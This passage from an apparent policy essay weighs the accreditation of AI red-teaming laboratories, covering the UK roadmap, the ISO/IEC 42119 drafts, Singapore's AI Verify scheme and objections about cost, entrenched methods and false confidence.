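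The UK government has postponed certifying testing processes and accrediting firms. Its September 2025 roadmap considered both, along with registering individual professionals, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded that the market was "not yet mature enough" for either and put professional standards first. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announces a follow-up group that includes UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. The group has an initial one-year term to work on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the information that assessors need. The National Physical Laboratory is also setting up a Centre for AI Measurement, which would be a suitable place to keep reference sets of labelled replies.

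### ISO/IEC 42119

Accreditation would be easier with an international method for red teaming. The ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to provide one, but the relevant parts are unfinished. ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems that applies existing software-testing standards to AI.

Part 7, the draft on red teaming, covers terms, the choice of risks and attacks, planning, and how to document findings for all types of AI systems. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025, and it was still at that early stage in March 2026. Under its stated scope, it will provide guidance rather than requirements, so a laboratory could follow it, but an accreditation body would find it hard to fail a laboratory that didn't.

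Part 8, which Singapore proposed, is narrower and potentially more useful. According to ISO/IEC, it will contain requirements and guidance for assessing systems that take text and produce text, with red teaming as one of the methods, and guidance on analysing and interpreting the results. In June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but the part was not yet close to publication. IMDA and EnterpriseSG say it builds on the Starter Kit, the guide that the AI Verify Foundation uses to assess testing firms, so firms accredited in Singapore may find the eventual standard familiar.

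Others are also writing criteria. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which will produce open testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for AI conformity assessment. Having several sets of criteria may be good at this stage, but mutual recognition will be less useful if each country accredits laboratories against a different set.

### Is it too early?

Critics of early accreditation fear that it would entrench poor methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warns that certifying AI testing processes could imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update their services. For example, a laboratory accredited in 2024 for a fixed list of jailbreaks would have had reason to keep using it after attackers had switched to other methods.

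A worse example comes from cryptography, where NIST's standards once included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, and its validation programme certified products that used it. In 2013 leaked documents strengthened cryptographers' suspicion that the US National Security Agency had built in a weakness, and NIST advised against using the method. The tests had correctly shown that the products followed the standard, but the standard was unsafe.

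An accreditation body can assess whether a laboratory knows how to validate new methods, rather than tie accreditation to a fixed list of attacks. Some laboratories already have a flexible scope, which lets them change methods within stated limits without a new assessment each time. Singapore's 12-month term also lets the AI Verify Foundation raise its requirements regularly. These arrangements answer much of the objection, but they require the accreditation body to have staff who can tell a good new method from a bad one.

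Cost and delay are harder problems to solve. The UK roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT security products. In that survey, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the price. The developer of a triage assistant might replace its language model twice in that time. Small testing firms would also have to pay for document control, internal audits and proficiency tests before winning any extra work.

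Singapore charges no application fee, and its first five firms include several specialists much smaller than PwC. But firms must still pay for their preparation, and the requirement to show financial sustainability could exclude a capable new firm. CREST requires firms to hold its penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, which makes entry harder for a team of clinicians and machine-learning engineers. Shared planted-fault sets and a public test server would help small firms most, because each would otherwise have to build its own.

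False confidence is the most serious danger for an assessor. Buyers may take a tester's badge as approval of the product, or assume that an accreditation in one field covers another. The card scans show that even a scheme with yearly practical examinations can let bad work through. Supporters can fairly reply that buyers already rely on weak evidence. The roadmap found that existing AI assurance certifications were of uncertain quality and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

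These objections are stronger for some parts of the work than for others. Experts agree fairly well on how to keep complete logs, control software versions and declare conflicts of interest, so accreditation bodies could examine red-team laboratories on those practices now. They agree much less on how to choose attacks or decide whether a reply about medicine is dangerous. Until reference sets and proficiency tests exist for those tasks, a laboratory's accreditation should explicitly exclude them. An assessor with a report from such a laboratory could spend less time checking that the log is complete and more time reading the 52 families and checking the judge.
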